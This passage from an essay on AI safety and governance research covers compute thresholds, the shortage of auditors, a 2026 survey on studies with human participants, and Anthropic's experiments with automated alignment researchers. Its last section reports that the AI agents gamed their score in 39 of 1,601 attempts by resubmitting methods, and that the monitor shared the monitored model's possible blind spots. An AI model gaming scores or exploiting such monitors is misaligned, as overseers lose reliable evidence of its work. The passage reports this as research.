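Later events support his view slightly more. By one estimate, the computation used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 17 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest models will soon cover many others. Better training methods can also make a small new model as capable as a large old one. Governments therefore need people who can keep revising the threshold, and a report is no substitute for them. But the experts couldn't prevent President Trump from revoking the executive order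 in January 2025.

### Rules that somebody has to check

Critics complain that too little governance research deals with practical matters such as audits, standards, enforcement and what AI systems do after release. A threshold, for example, is of little use unless someone can find out who has crossed it. The complaint has some support, since few papers study AI systems in use and few at the main conferences deal with policy.

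Strauss and colleagues describe one of the gaps. Many businesses build products on an AI company's model, and these products may lack the protections that the company adds to its own chatbot. AI companies publish advice on how to add such protections, but there is little or no published research on how many businesses follow it or how well the protections work. A regulator would want to know both before deciding whether to make the advice a rule. Anthropic has a tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it covered only users of Anthropic's own app.

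*Technical governance research* is meant to fill gaps of this kind. It uses methods from computer science and engineering to help people make rules for AI and check that companies obey them. A technical governance researcher might look for a way for an outsider to confirm that alignment researchers have succeeded in making a model behave well. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, Ben Cottier asked how an international watchdog could detect that somebody was training a large model. He also wanted research on off-switches, which are harder to build than they sound because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts. David Krueger wanted researchers to find out what a rule could achieve in practice, for instance whether a ban on using AI agents for political manipulation would work, or whether governments would have to control the release of the agents themselves.

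Some of this work depends on access that only a law or a company can give. Drug makers, car makers and airlines face independent tests and compulsory disclosure, but Strauss and colleagues found no equivalent for AI. They recommend giving researchers access to operating records in a standard form, which existing monitoring software could supply. They think the law would probably have to protect companies that share these records, because the records might be used against them in court.

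Demand for these skills is growing. Illinois, California and the EU all adopted new audit or enforcement duties in 2026. These duties require people who can decide what evidence counts as passing, run or repeat the tests, and notice what is missing from a company's safety report. Officials who want to impose a penalty also need evidence that will survive an appeal.

Suppose 15 developers each need a yearly audit, and each audit takes six people three months. That is 22.5 full-time jobs. This is a small number for an economy, but METR, one of the largest independent groups that test advanced models, had an estimated 31 technical staff in 2025. AI companies employ many of the other people who can do this work, and someone who has just left a company is a poor choice to audit it.

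Philanthropists and training programmes have begun to respond. MATS now has a technical governance track, and Binghamton's new centre plans to test commercial systems. But a 12-week research project doesn't teach students to run an inspection that a hostile lawyer will later examine. People who have audited banks or investigated air accidents know how to do this, and they could learn about AI. A field that trains mostly young researchers will find it hard to supply such people, and this is probably the clearest case of a wrong mix of theory and practice in governance.

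### Research that needs people

Some questions about safety and regulation depend on how people behave as well as on the machine. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) cite explainable AI as a cautionary example. Researchers built many tools to explain a system's outputs, assuming that explanations would help people make good decisions. When others tested such tools on real users, they found that explanations could lead people to rely too much on the system and make worse decisions.

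To find out why such studies are rare in AI safety and ethics, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, and published the results in August 2026. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, and over 90% were in North America or Europe. Thirty-two were technical researchers, 26 studied AI's social effects, 25 worked on governance, and 10 on ethical and other normative questions.

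In every field, respondents valued research with human participants more than they practised it. They rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly):

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
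| Ethics rules | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

The low ratings for careers and publications are surprising, given how strongly academic rewards seem to favour quick papers. But a lack of time may be part of the same problem. One interviewee knew someone who ran large studies of people and wanted to return to benchmarks, which take only a few months. The same interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another interviewee had to drop a $300,000 study after losing a grant.

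Several interviewees also had mentors or institutions that opposed this kind of work or saw no value in it. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making their thesis look like an ordinary AI thesis.

Technical researchers valued human studies less than social researchers did, though the difference depended on the danger. The study's estimates imply that for a serious current danger, technical researchers still rated methods that involve people as more useful than the alternatives. For a serious future danger, such as human extinction, they rated the two about equally. The equal rating is reasonable for extinction, which researchers can't reproduce in a study with participants. It is harder to defend for AI systems that manipulate people, because researchers can already test those systems on volunteers.

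One interviewee, a manager at a non-profit, funds fellowships for university students to do this research. Bo and colleagues connect this to a broader view that universities are the best place for it, because they have ethics review committees and are more neutral than companies. Interviewees at non-profits and in industry said the lack of such committees held them back. Another interviewee thought companies should keep doing this research but follow academic standards.

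There were too few interviews to represent the views of the whole field. The people who agreed to an interview probably already liked research with human participants, and all six authors have done such research. But the point about ethics committees doesn't depend on the sample. A non-profit can rent computers within a day but would need much longer to set up a trustworthy ethics review, which universities already have. Funders who want this research therefore have a good reason to fund it at universities.

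### If machines run the experiments

The balance could change again if AI systems take over much of the experimental work. Anthropic explains in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it is trying this because AI models already help to build their successors, and safety research needs similar help to keep up. In a first experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

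A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one GPU. It then received a score and tried again. The copies could read one another's results but could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

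The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. If a model scored 0.4 on a benchmark before training and 0.85 afterwards, the method had closed 0.45 of a possible 0.6, or 75%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

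Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea and no chance to test or improve it. Anthropic says that the AI closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but the AI's figure comes from the best of more than 150 attempts, while the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that the AI's method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at about 65% if the 20% means percentage points,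 or 71% if it means a relative improvement. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's abilities intact, so the AI had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

Five AI researchers working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost at most $960, while one person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. The AI figure excludes the GPUs, and neither figure includes the work of building and checking the benchmarks. Giving the AI a human idea to start from made no measurable difference to its results.

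Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet's training closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet aimed directly at that audit, while Anthropic's normal training has to address much more than these ten failures.

Anthropic's blog titles the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's own title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. That limit matters because an AI can't improve a score that nobody has worked out how to measure. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which the AI resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher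 score by chance. The monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the blind spots of the model it monitored.

Bowkis and colleagues had warned about this kind of shared error three months earlier. They also expect mistakes by AIs doing research to be harder to find than people's, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to make their task crisp. Deciding whether a better score means a future system is safe is still fuzzy, and they leave that to people.

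Both theory and experiment include crisp tasks and fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a theorem as crisp, so AI may take over much of the theorists' work too. People would still have to choose which theorem to prove or which behaviour to measure, and judge whether the result applies to the systems they fear. If AI does take over the crisp tasks, it makes less sense to train large numbers of newcomers to run standard experiments on known failures. MATS, for example, may soon seem to give too much weight to technical skill when it selects people for experimental research.

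A university group could use Chen and colleagues' approach, since the code is public and the models it trained are small enough for an academic with four GPUs. The group could then spend its own time building tests for failures that nobody has measured yet, which reviewers may value less than a better score on an existing test. Studies of people will remain slow. An AI can draft the questionnaire and analyse the answers, but researchers who want to know whether a year of talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier have to recruit volunteers and wait a year.
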